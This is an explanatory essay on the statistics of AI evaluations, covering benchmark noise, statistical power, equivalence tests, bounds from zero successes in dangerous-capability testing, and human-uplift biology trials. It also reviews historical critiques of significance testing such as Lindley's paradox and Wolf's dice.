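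Noise from answers matters especially for agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 agent setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Each setup's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences grew into different strategies. Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the runs identical either, and it lowered one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

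*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis in which detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs and a one-point gain about 36. These figures match a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs and leave out the noise from the choice of tasks. Nine runs can therefore show that a new version is better at these 500 issues, but not that it is better at fixing software issues generally. Wang criticizes the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench, a set of difficult command-line tasks, for leaving the same noise out of its confidence intervals. Leaving it out is legitimate only if the evaluator cares about those particular tasks, as with a driving test whose questions are public.

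Luck mostly affects borderline tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), one agent attempted each of 32 scenarios five times. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall score was fairly stable, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but scores on single tasks can vary widely. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model earned 80% of the points on one run and 10% on another.

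Some benchmarks now run each task several times. *DeltaSelect* (2026) notes that the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five trials per task, and that the coding benchmark DeepSWE uses four.

### Why small studies exaggerate

A test with low power misses most real changes, and it also distorts the ones it finds. With 500 questions and 16% flips, an observed change has to reach 3.5 points to be significant. If the true gain is two points, the test detects it only when luck has added at least another 1.5, so every significant gain is an overestimate. The normal approximation gives these results:

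| True gain (points) | Power | Average size of a significant change (points) | Significant changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 4.3 | 7% |
| 2 | 20% | 4.5 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 61% | 5.1 | almost none |
| 5 | 80% | 5.6 | almost none |

When the true gain is one point, the significant results overstate it more than fourfold on average, and about one in 14 of them shows a decline. Statisticians call these Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors. They become a problem when people look mainly at significant results, such as when a lab runs many small comparisons and announces the significant gains. If a developer's releases usually gain a point or two, the four-point gain in the table is probably partly luck, even though it passed the test.

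Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, brought this concern to language-model research. They examined GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that was then a standard yardstick, and compared each task's minimum detectable effect with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record:

| GLUE task | Test examples | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
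|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the first three, the typical record-setting gain was too small for the test set to detect reliably. Only an estimated 46% of all the comparisons in the study had adequate power. These estimates depend on a regression that predicts how often two models agree, because most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. GLUE has long been too easy for new models, but small gains at high scores are still hard to detect.

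Card and colleagues also describe a method for cases that no formula fits, such as ratings by several human judges. The evaluator writes a program that simulates results with a chosen true change, tests them for significance, and repeats this thousands of times. The power is the share of simulations that give a significant result. Card and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible changes and warn against using the observed change. Power calculated from the observed change adds no information beyond the p-value, and it is too high when the observed change is exaggerated.

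### What people report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. According to the summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of the benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The articles date from 2018 to 2024 and come from academic venues, so we can infer little from this figure about how AI companies compare their own releases.

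Kotawala looked at public leaderboards instead. Of 40 comparisons among five open models on four benchmarks, 11 were "unresolved", meaning that the benchmark had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. These 11 included all seven gaps of two points or less and none above five points. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were unresolved.

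That sounds worse than it is, because Kotawala uses the observed gap, so "unresolved" amounts to a p-value above about 0.005. Kotawala more or less concedes this by saying that the measure adds no information to the p-value for a single pair. The 500-question table would also count as unresolved. The safer conclusion is that future benchmarks should have more questions if they are meant to detect gaps this small.

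A few recent projects do plan this way. *Qistas* (2026), a test of whether models treat groups fairly, enlarged its set of refusal questions from 30 pairs to 50 after a power analysis. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a search for biases that models don't mention, reports minimum detectable effects alongside its results. With 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs, the smallest biases it detected were 1.5 to 2.2 points.

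### Small evaluations of advanced capabilities

Hard, realistic tasks are expensive to write and run, so evaluations of the most advanced capabilities tend to be small. Wang notes that leading agent benchmarks often have fewer than 1,000 tasks and that Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100. The table shows roughly what change an evaluation of each size can detect with one answer per task. The last column uses Wang's rule of thumb for a model that scores 50%.

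| Evaluation | Tasks | Minimum detectable effect, 16% flips (points) | Same, 25% flips (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (taken as 100) | <100 | 11 | 14 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 9 | 11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Repeating each task helps. If three quarters of the noise comes from answers varying between trials, five trials per task would lower the 14 points to about nine. But a new release can easily gain less than nine points, and that gain can still matter.

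With very few flips, the normal approximation is unreliable, and an exact test is stricter. Five flips can't be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level, because even if all five are gains, the p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. According to a calculation in *Qistas*, a test with nine flips reaches 80% power only if each flip has at least a 91% chance of going in the same direction. Detecting a three-to-one imbalance takes about 30 flips.

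Suppose an evaluation of a dangerous skill has 50 tasks, and the old version of a model fails all of them. The new version must pass at least six for the difference to be statistically significant. If its true pass rate has risen to 5%, which might be enough to worry a safety team, it will pass six or more only about 4% of the time. The rate would have to reach about 15% for the test to have 80% power.

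A single success on a hard task is informative, even without a large sample, if the model couldn't have succeeded by guessing. Wang acknowledges that nobody would ask for a second example if a model solved an important open problem, and one pass on a dangerous task does show that the version can sometimes do it. But Wang argues that such an evaluation usually produces only failures, which reveal little, and that comparisons need ordinary statistics again once successes start to appear. A pass by the new version also doesn't show that the old one was incapable, since a version with a 5% chance of passing each task would fail all 50 about 8% of the time.

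## What can be concluded when a test finds no significant change?

If an evaluator gives the 50 dangerous tasks to both versions and finds no significant difference, they can't conclude that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. The test would miss a rise in the true pass rate from zero to 5% about 96% of the time.

How much a non-significant result is worth depends on the power of the test. For someone who knows only that the test failed to reject, the likelihood ratio in favor of no change, compared with a change of a stated size, is

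(1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − power)

The table uses a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the last column, the change and no change were equally plausible beforehand.

| Power | Likelihood ratio for no change | Probability that the change is real after all |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 46% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 34% |
| 80% | 4.8 | 17% |
| 95% | 19 | 5% |

Even with the conventional 80% power, about one chance in six remains that the test missed the change.

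A confidence interval is a better guide than the non-significant result alone, because it shows which sizes of change are consistent with the data. P-values of 0.06 and 0.9 are both non-significant at the 0.05 level, but their intervals usually cover very different ranges of change. If the interval includes a change large enough to matter, the evaluator hasn't ruled that change out.

### Making the change the null hypothesis

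To show that nothing important changed, an evaluator has to swap the usual hypotheses and reject the null hypothesis that the versions differ by at least some margin Δ. They need to choose Δ before seeing the results, because almost any result looks like "no important change" if the margin is wide enough.

An equivalence test does this in both directions. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), first tests whether the new version is worse by Δ or more, then whether it is better by Δ or more. With an observed change D, the two statistics are

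(D + Δ) / standard error and (Δ − D) / standard error

The evaluator can claim equivalence at the 5% level only if both test statistics exceed 1.645, which happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

Suppose that, on the 500 questions, a compressed copy misses 20 that the original got right and gets 20 right that the original missed. The scores are identical and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1. But the standard error is 1.26 points, so the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.1 to 2.1. The developer can claim that the copy is equivalent to within three points, but not to within two. If the two true scores are equal, showing equivalence to within two points with 80% power takes about 1,700 questions.

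When only one direction matters, the evaluator runs one of the two tests. A non-inferiority test has the null hypothesis that the new version is worse by at least Δ. In the 500-question table from earlier, the new version gained four points with a standard error of 1.78. With a margin of two points, the statistic is 6/1.78, or 3.4, so the evaluator can confidently rule out a loss of two points or more. If the questions tested a dangerous skill, the evaluator would want to rule out a gain instead. With a margin of five points, the statistic is 1/1.78, or 0.56, and the p-value is 0.29, so the evaluator can't rule out a gain of five points or more.

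A large benchmark can show that any loss in capability is small. Kübler and colleagues' three tests did not flag the FP8-dynamic copy of the 8B Llama model, whose accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points over 25,282 questions, with 7.6% of answers flipping between right and wrong. If the questions are treated as independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true loss is about 0.34 points, which is much more useful to a developer than knowing only that the tests found no significant change.

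In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend equivalence tests after non-significant results in studies of uplift, which is the gain in what people achieve with access to a model. They argue that such studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioral science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They therefore ask for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern. Their example is a fivefold uplift, a margin so wide that a model that tripled the number of people who could complete a dangerous task would fall inside it.

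### Zero successes in n trials

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often compare a model version's success rate with a fixed threshold, and often see no successes. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) uses a one-sided test for the claim that a capability is absent. The null hypothesis is that the true success rate is at or above a threshold p₀, and the evaluator has to collect enough failures to reject it.

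If the true rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3.00, the bound is roughly 3/n. With 50 failures in 50 tasks, this rule gives 6%, and the exact bound is 5.8%.

Ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 trials, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is 0.0495 while 0.99²⁹⁸ is just above 0.05. A plan that tolerates one success needs more trials:

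| Threshold to rule out | Trials needed, no successes | Trials needed, at most one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The evaluator has to choose the plan in advance. Someone who runs 299 trials, sees one success, and then adds another 174 to reach 473 gets two chances to clear the version. If the version's true success rate is exactly 1%, the probability of wrongly clearing it rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential procedure that lets evaluators check the results repeatedly and needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

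Reversing the burden of proof means that harmless versions can fail. A version with a true rate of 0.5%, half the threshold, has only a 22% chance of producing no successes in 299 trials. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. The 473-trial plan raises this to 92%, so tolerating one success may be worth the extra trials. Evaluators therefore still need to consider power, which here is the probability of clearing a version whose true rate is below the threshold.

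According to their abstract, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published data and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The abstract doesn't name the evaluations, but the claim is believable because 50 or 100 tasks are far too few to rule out a 1% rate.

The formula also assumes independent trials. Suppose an evaluator runs a model version on 50 tasks six times each and records 300 failures. If those trials were independent, the failures would seem to rule out a success rate above 1%. But suppose the version always succeeds on 2% of the possible tasks and always fails on the rest. Its overall success rate is then 2%, yet there is a 36% chance that a random set of 50 tasks contains none it can do, and repeating the tasks doesn't change that chance. When results vary mostly from task to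 task, the n in 3/n is closer to 50 than to 300.

The bound also applies only to the version as the evaluators ran it, with their prompts and tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish upper limits on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have drawn out its best performance. With further training or better supporting software, a model may succeed at tasks it used to fail. Running more trials with the same setup reduces the statistical error but not this uncertainty. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers an argument from inability good enough for systems with low capabilities, but thinks confidence in it should fall as results approach the danger threshold.

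### "At most a mild uplift"

An early dispute about a non-significant safety result concerned OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Researchers recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The experts assigned to GPT-4 got a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. All participants completed five written tasks covering stages in the creation of a biological threat, and graders who didn't know who had used the model scored the answers out of 10.

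Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 points for students, and average completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that the model gives at most a mild uplift. A forum post linked to the study under the title *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*.

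OpenAI's study was too small to show that there was no effect. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects. With 25 people in each group, an ordinary two-sided test has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations. If the evaluator divides the 5% significance level among ten comparisons (five tasks for each of the two kinds of participant), the difference has to be at least about one standard deviation for the same power.

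Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected to this study's use of a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Researchers use this correction to avoid running many tests without a clear hypothesis and reporting whichever one happens to work. Marcus argued that this study had one obvious question, whether access to a model makes people more accurate, and that a simple t-test on the combined accuracy scores would have been significant. He also pointed out that a study can reject a null hypothesis but cannot prove one. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, likewise reports that the results would have been significant without the correction.

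Marcus seems right about the main question, since a correction would be reasonable for deciding which of the five tasks the model helped with, but not for deciding whether it helped overall. Some of his supporting figures are weaker. He notes that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compares this to five coins all landing tails, a 1-in-32 event. But the same experts did all five tasks, so if chance had put slightly stronger people in the GPT-4 group, that group would probably have led on most of them. He also highlights a task on which four of 25 experts with the model reached the level of concern, and one of 25 without it. But a one-sided exact test on those figures gives a p-value of 0.17.

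A correction makes the null hypothesis harder to reject, whatever that hypothesis is, and recognizing this helps settle the dispute. If the null hypothesis is "no uplift", a strict correction makes danger harder to detect, which is why Vaccaro and colleagues want lenient corrections in uplift studies. But a strict correction makes a version harder to clear if the null hypothesis is "dangerous until shown otherwise". Suppose an evaluator tests ten dangerous skills separately at the 5% level, and the version is exactly at the threshold on all of them. The evaluator then has a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one skill. The Bonferroni correction that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply to this case would raise the number of failures needed per skill from 299 to 528.

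### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization Active Site, tested whether models help people do physical laboratory work, whereas OpenAI's participants only wrote answers. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and received no scientific instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off.

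The preregistered primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without access (6.6%). In the table, a risk ratio above 1 means that the group with models succeeded more often.

| Outcome | Difference (points) | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | One-sided p-value |
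|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Pipetting | +4.2 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | +13.6 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | −2.8 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | +6.3 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | +3.8 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

The researchers planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and chose a sample size that would give 90% power to detect that difference. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had much less power than planned. If the true success rate without models was the observed 6.6% and access doubled it to 13.2%, a normal approximation gives 39% power to detect the doubling, and the more conservative exact test that the researchers used has only about 29%. Hong and colleagues report 36% power for an odds ratio of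 2, which is a slightly smaller effect. Detecting a doubling with 95% power would have required roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as the trial had.

The data are a little more informative than this verdict suggests, because the group with models did slightly worse. With the best-fitting success rates for each hypothesis, the results are about 2.6 times as probable if models made no difference as if they doubled the success rate, which is still weak evidence.

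The conclusion to draw from the trial depends on the margin. The confidence interval for the primary outcome has an upper limit of 2.62, so the trial provides good evidence against a threefold uplift, and against the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, but it cannot rule out a doubling. The result is therefore reassuring to someone who worries only about a fivefold increase, but inconclusive for someone who considers a doubling dangerous.

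Cell culture showed the clearest sign of a benefit. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, with a p-value of 0.025. This second comparison is less reliable than it looks, because leaving out people who stopped attending can unbalance randomized groups and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. The result for all 153 people, a one-sided p-value of 0.059, is the better one to use.

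### A model chosen after the results

Because most tasks had so few successes, Hong and colleagues combined all five in a Bayesian hierarchical model, which pools information across related tasks and people through a common distribution. The model estimated that access to an AI model multiplies success on a "typical" task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. If the posterior distribution is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, these figures imply about a 13% chance that access at least doubles success. This is more useful to a safety team than "P = 0.759", which doesn't give the probability of an effect that large.

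The observed risk ratio for the three core tasks was 0.79, but the hierarchical model raised the estimate to 1.32 by sharing information among tasks. Using the other tasks this way is legitimate if AI models help with all the tasks to a similar degree. The participants' chat logs give some reason to doubt that they do. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but frequently gave incorrect genetic sequences and reagents for molecular cloning, the only individual task on which the group with AI models did worse.

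The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial. They fitted four models, which differed in whether they pooled the tasks and whether they allowed for differences in individual skill. They picked one by cross-validation, which checks how well each model predicts data left out when fitting it. Allowing for individual skill greatly improved the predictions. Pooling the tasks made little difference. The chosen model, which pooled them, scored −309.0, and the version that kept them separate scored −310.8 (higher is better).

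The 85.5% probability takes the selected model as given, so it doesn't include the uncertainty about which model to use. The researchers turned to this analysis because the planned tests had too few successes to work with, and nobody knows what they would have tried if the data had been different, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. Still, all four models gave broadly similar pooled estimates, although their estimates for single tasks differed, so 1.42 is a reasonable best guess. The evidence would be stronger if a new trial specified the same model in advance and got a similar estimate.

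Two other changes to the plan are less worrying. The researchers replaced a test based on the normal approximation with the exact test, and lowered the amount of virus that counted as success. They made both changes before learning which participants had used models, so they couldn't have chosen either change to favor one group.

Hong and colleagues also broke the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. The group with models was ahead at 21 of them, and a Bayesian analysis estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people progress. The 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who reaches a late step has already been counted at the earlier ones. Measuring partial progress still makes sense in a trial where only nine people finished the core tasks.

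### A large effect on computer-based tasks

Another trial from February 2026 gave novices some of the same models and found a large effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on eight biology benchmarks that they could complete at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Participants with models did better than those using only the internet on seven of the eight. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult laboratory troubleshooting questions, they averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for the internet-only group.

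Zhang and colleagues describe participants with models as 4.16 times more accurate overall (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, so it overstates the increase in accuracy. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The design was also less uniform than Active Site's. The researchers randomly assigned the 47 participants with science or engineering backgrounds who did the long coding tasks, but had the other ten alternate between working with and without models. Those ten answered the written and multiple-choice questions, so the large gains on those benchmarks come from a small group, though each person served as their own comparison.

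Low power doesn't explain why the two trials disagree. An odds ratio of 4.16 would have raised the success rate in Active Site's laboratory from 6.6% to about 23%, and the exact test would have had roughly an 85% chance of detecting that increase. The difference in tasks is a more plausible explanation. A model can answer a multiple-choice question by itself, but it can't keep cells alive. On most of the benchmarks with comparable data, the best model working alone beat the novices using models, while participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

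The computer-based trial also found no significant difference on Long-Form Virology, a set of extended design problems on which participants scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, which removed the need to search for it. They also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions. Both problems could have hidden a real benefit, and a larger sample would not have fixed either.

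## What do significance tests leave out, and how do their defenders reply?

Significant results have limits too. Of the 500 benchmark questions, 80 flipped between the two versions, 50 in favor of the new one and 30 in favor of the old, which gave an exact p-value of 0.033. From the 1930s onward, several scientists argued that a p-value can't support a conclusion such as that the new training method worked as planned, because the only hypothesis used to calculate it is that nothing changed.

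### Improbable compared with what?

Joseph Berkson, an American physician and statistician, objected in *Tests of Significance Considered as Evidence* (1942) that improbable data count against a hypothesis only if some alternative makes them more probable. Only about one person in 50,000 is an albino, so a random sample of 100 people will very rarely include one. If a sample does, the logic of a significance test would lead us to doubt that the population is human. Berkson thought the rational response would be to ask what else the population could be.

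The 80 flips show how much depends on the alternative. If the new version wins a share θ of the flips, the likelihood ratio against "no change" is

(θ / 0.5)⁵⁰ × ((1 − θ) / 0.5)³⁰

The table gives this ratio for several alternatives. The middle column shows the score gain each alternative implies if 16% of questions flip.

| Share of flips the new version wins | True gain (points) | Probability of the data, relative to "no change" |
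|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 60% | 3.2 | 11 |
| 62.5% (the best fit) | 4.0 | 12.5 |
| 70% | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 1/54 |
| 90% | 12.8 | 1/160,000,000 |
| Any share from 50% to 100%, equally likely | | 3.3 |
| Any share from 0% to 100%, equally likely | | 1.7 |

The p-value is 0.033 whichever row the evaluator has in mind. If the developer had predicted that nine flips in ten would be gains, the data would be 160 million times more probable under no change than under that prediction, even though the improvement is significant. An evaluator with no idea what to expect gets a Bayes factor of only 1.7 in favor of a change, because the average includes many rates that fit the data badly. If a change and no change were equally plausible beforehand, that leaves a 37% probability that nothing changed.

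The alternatives must be limited somehow, or every null hypothesis would be rejected. The physicist Edwin Jaynes, in his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003), described a "sure-thing hypothesis" under which the data had to come out exactly as they did. Here it would specify in advance which 50 questions improved and which 30 got worse, making the data about 10²⁴ times as probable as "no change" does. Schiffels (2017), in *Hypothesis testing without Alternatives*, follows Jaynes in giving such hypotheses no prior probability and comparing the null hypothesis with the best member of a reasonable class. For the flips, a reasonable class is every constant win rate. The best of these makes the data 12.5 times as probable as "no change" does, which is a useful upper limit for the class.

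### Results that did not occur

A significance test adds up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the one observed. It can't rely on the probability of the observed result alone, because any single result is improbable when many are possible. If nothing changed, the chance of exactly 50 gains in 80 flips is 0.7%, but even the chance of a 40–40 split is only 9%.

Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist who developed a Bayesian theory of testing, objected in *Theory of Probability* (1939) that counting results more extreme than the observed one means rejecting a hypothesis for failing to predict results that never happened. He called this "a remarkable procedure" and thought the absence of those results should, if anything, count in the hypothesis's favor.

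The p-value also depends on the evaluator's plans, because it counts results that did not occur. Suppose a model passes eight of ten tasks and fails the tenth, and the null hypothesis is a pass rate of 0.5. If the evaluator planned to run ten tasks, the one-sided p-value is 0.055. If they planned to stop at the second failure, a result at least as extreme is any run that lasts ten tasks or more. This requires at most one failure in the first nine tasks, which has a probability of 10/512, so the p-value is 0.020. The model's answers are the same in both cases, but the result is significant at the 0.05 level only under the second plan. The likelihood ratio for a pass rate of 0.8 against 0.5 is 6.9 under both plans.

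In *Statistical significance and its critics* (2022), the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo and the statistician David Hand say they think the p-value's dependence on plans is a strength. They use an explanation from the statisticians David Cox and David Hinkley. An evaluator who accepts eight passes as evidence of improvement would have to accept nine or ten as even stronger evidence. If eight passes were observed, the p-value is the probability that this evaluator would mistakenly declare evidence of improvement if there were no improvement. On this view, results that didn't occur matter because they show how the procedure would have behaved, and changing the stopping plan changes the procedure.

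This is a good reply for someone choosing a rule to use repeatedly, but it does not resolve Jeffreys's objection if the goal is to learn about this model from these ten answers.

### Null hypotheses known to be false

In an earlier paper, *Some Difficulties of Interpretation Encountered in the Application of the Chi-Square Test* (1938), Berkson noted that large samples nearly always give small p-values. No real data follow a textbook distribution exactly, and a large enough sample will reveal the difference. He questioned the point of running the test on a small sample if we already know how it would come out on a huge one.

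The psychologist Paul Meehl applied this criticism to his whole field in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967). He described data on 55,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota, with 45 miscellaneous variables that included birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. Of all the pairs of variables, 91% had a statistically significant relationship. If nearly everything is related to everything else, a worthless theory that predicts only the direction of a difference has about a 50% chance of being right, and a large sample will confirm it when it is. Meehl contrasted this with physics, where theories predict a number, so more precise measurement makes them harder to confirm rather than easier, as in psychology.

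In AI evaluation, the null hypothesis is sometimes true or very nearly true. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model, they had no reason to expect a difference in its true score. Two versions with different weights are very unlikely to have exactly the same true score, but most benchmarks are too small for a tiny difference to guarantee that a test rejects the null. If 16% of questions flip between right and wrong, detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points with 80% power takes about 1.3 million questions.

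Meehl's point about direction applies more often. "The new version will score higher" is a weak prediction, because even useless changes from training will raise the model's score about half the time.

Defenders reply that the null hypothesis needn't be "no difference". Mayo and Hand cite an AstraZeneca Covid vaccine trial whose null hypothesis was that the vaccine's efficacy was at most 30%. An evaluator can likewise test the hypothesis that the new version gained at most two points. For the four-point gain in the 500-question table, the one-sided p-value is 0.13, so the evaluator can't reject that hypothesis. Testing against a meaningful amount answers the objection that everyone knew the null hypothesis was false. It doesn't make it any safer to infer a theory about the cause from a significant difference, and here the defenders agree with Meehl. Mayo and Hand quote a later paper of his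 on this point and call the practice "particularly pernicious".

### Wolf's dice

Jaynes thought the tests also fail to use what people already know about how the data arose. His best example comes from the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf, who rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times in the mid-19th century and recorded every result. Jaynes analyzed one of the dice in *Where Do We Stand on Maximum Entropy?* (1979), and the blog post *Wolf's Dice* later discussed the same data.

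The usual goodness-of-fit test squares the gap between the observed and expected count for each face, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. For this die the total is 271. A fair die would give a total above 11.1 only 5% of the time, so this die was certainly not fair, but the test doesn't show anything more about it.

Jaynes considered how someone makes a die. Hollowing out the spots removes the most material from the six and the least from the one, which is on the opposite side. A die tends to land with its lighter side up, so faces with more spots should come up more often. The maker also has to cut a cube, and while getting two dimensions equal is fairly easy, the last cut is likely to leave the third a little too long or too short. If an axis is too long, the two faces at its ends should both come up less often. Faces 3 and 4 are opposite each other and were both rare,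 which suggests that their axis was too long.

These two defects need only two adjustable numbers, one for the effect of the spots and one for the long axis. Fitting both to the rolls gives the last column:

| Face | Observed | Expected from a fair die | Expected with the two defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,246 | 3,333 | 3,287 |
| 2 | 3,449 | 3,333 | 3,393 |
| 3 | 2,897 | 3,333 | 2,823 |
| 4 | 2,841 | 3,333 | 2,915 |
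| 5 | 3,635 | 3,333 | 3,731 |
| 6 | 3,932 | 3,333 | 3,852 |

The goodness-of-fit statistic falls from 271 to 9.4. Jaynes identified the long axis after looking at the results, so some of that improvement would be expected even if his explanation were wrong. But the data could still have contradicted his explanation. If only one axis is the wrong length, the other two pairs of opposite faces should be about equally common, since the effect of the spots nearly cancels within a pair. Faces 1 and 6 came up 7,178 times and faces 2 and 5 came up 7,084 times, a difference of 94, which is less than one standard error.

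The evidence on the spots is more mixed. Six should come up more often than one, by a wider margin than five over two, and four should come up slightly more often than three. The first prediction was right, but three came up more often than four. With two fitted numbers, a statistic of 9.4 has a p-value of about 0.025. Jaynes first judged the fit by a more lenient standard that gives about 0.10, and later admitted that his argument for it was hasty. Faces 2, 3 and 6, which meet at one corner, all came up more often than the two defects predict, so a chip at that corner would be a natural next guess.

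A physical explanation can also be checked without rolling the die. Someone with Wolf's die and calipers could measure the long axis. In *Cuboidal Dice and Gibbs Distributions*, Riemer, Stoyan and Obreschkow (2013) give a formula that predicts the probability of each face from the lengths of the sides, and their experiments support it. They also found that the surface the dice land on can change the probabilities, so an accurate prediction would require knowing something about Wolf's table.

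The McNemar test on the 80 flips detects an imbalance between gains and losses but doesn't distinguish among its possible causes. The goodness-of-fit test on the die has the same limitation.

### Lindley's paradox

A significance test and a Bayes factor can also point in opposite directions. Jeffreys had noticed this, and the British statistician Dennis Lindley made it famous in *A Statistical Paradox* (1957). Suppose the p-value stays the same while the number of flips grows:

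| Gains | Losses | Share won | p-value (approximate) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 62.5% | 0.025 | 1.7 for a change |
| 4,100 | 3,900 | 51.25% | 0.025 | 5.9 for no change |
| 401,000 | 399,000 | 50.125% | 0.025 | 59 for no change |

The Bayes factors assume that, if there was a change, every win rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. With F flips and a result z standard errors from an even split, the Bayes factor in favor of "no change" is approximately

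√(2F/π) × e^(−z²/2)

The second part depends only on z, so it is the same in every row. The first part grows with the number of flips. In the last row, the data rule out nearly all the rates that the alternative allowed, which lowers the alternative's average probability. "No change" predicted a share of 50%, close to the 50.125% observed.

Something similar happens with the 70B model using the 8-bit cache, which Kübler and colleagues flagged for 453 losses against 395 gains. If damage means that losses make up anywhere from 50% to 100% of the flips, with every rate equally likely, the Bayes factor is 1.6 in favor of no damage. If the range is only 50% to 60%, which seems more realistic for light compression, the Bayes factor is about 3 in favor of damage. The paradox therefore depends partly on how vague the alternative hypothesis is.

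It also depends on giving "no change" its own substantial prior probability, typically one half. Mayo and Hand cite the statisticians George Casella and Roger Berger, who argued that this biases the comparison toward the null hypothesis as much as possible. Without that extra prior probability on a win rate of exactly 50%, the conflict largely disappears in one-sided tests. If every win rate was equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability that the new version wins half the flips or fewer is 1.3%, close to the exact one-sided p-value of 1.6%.

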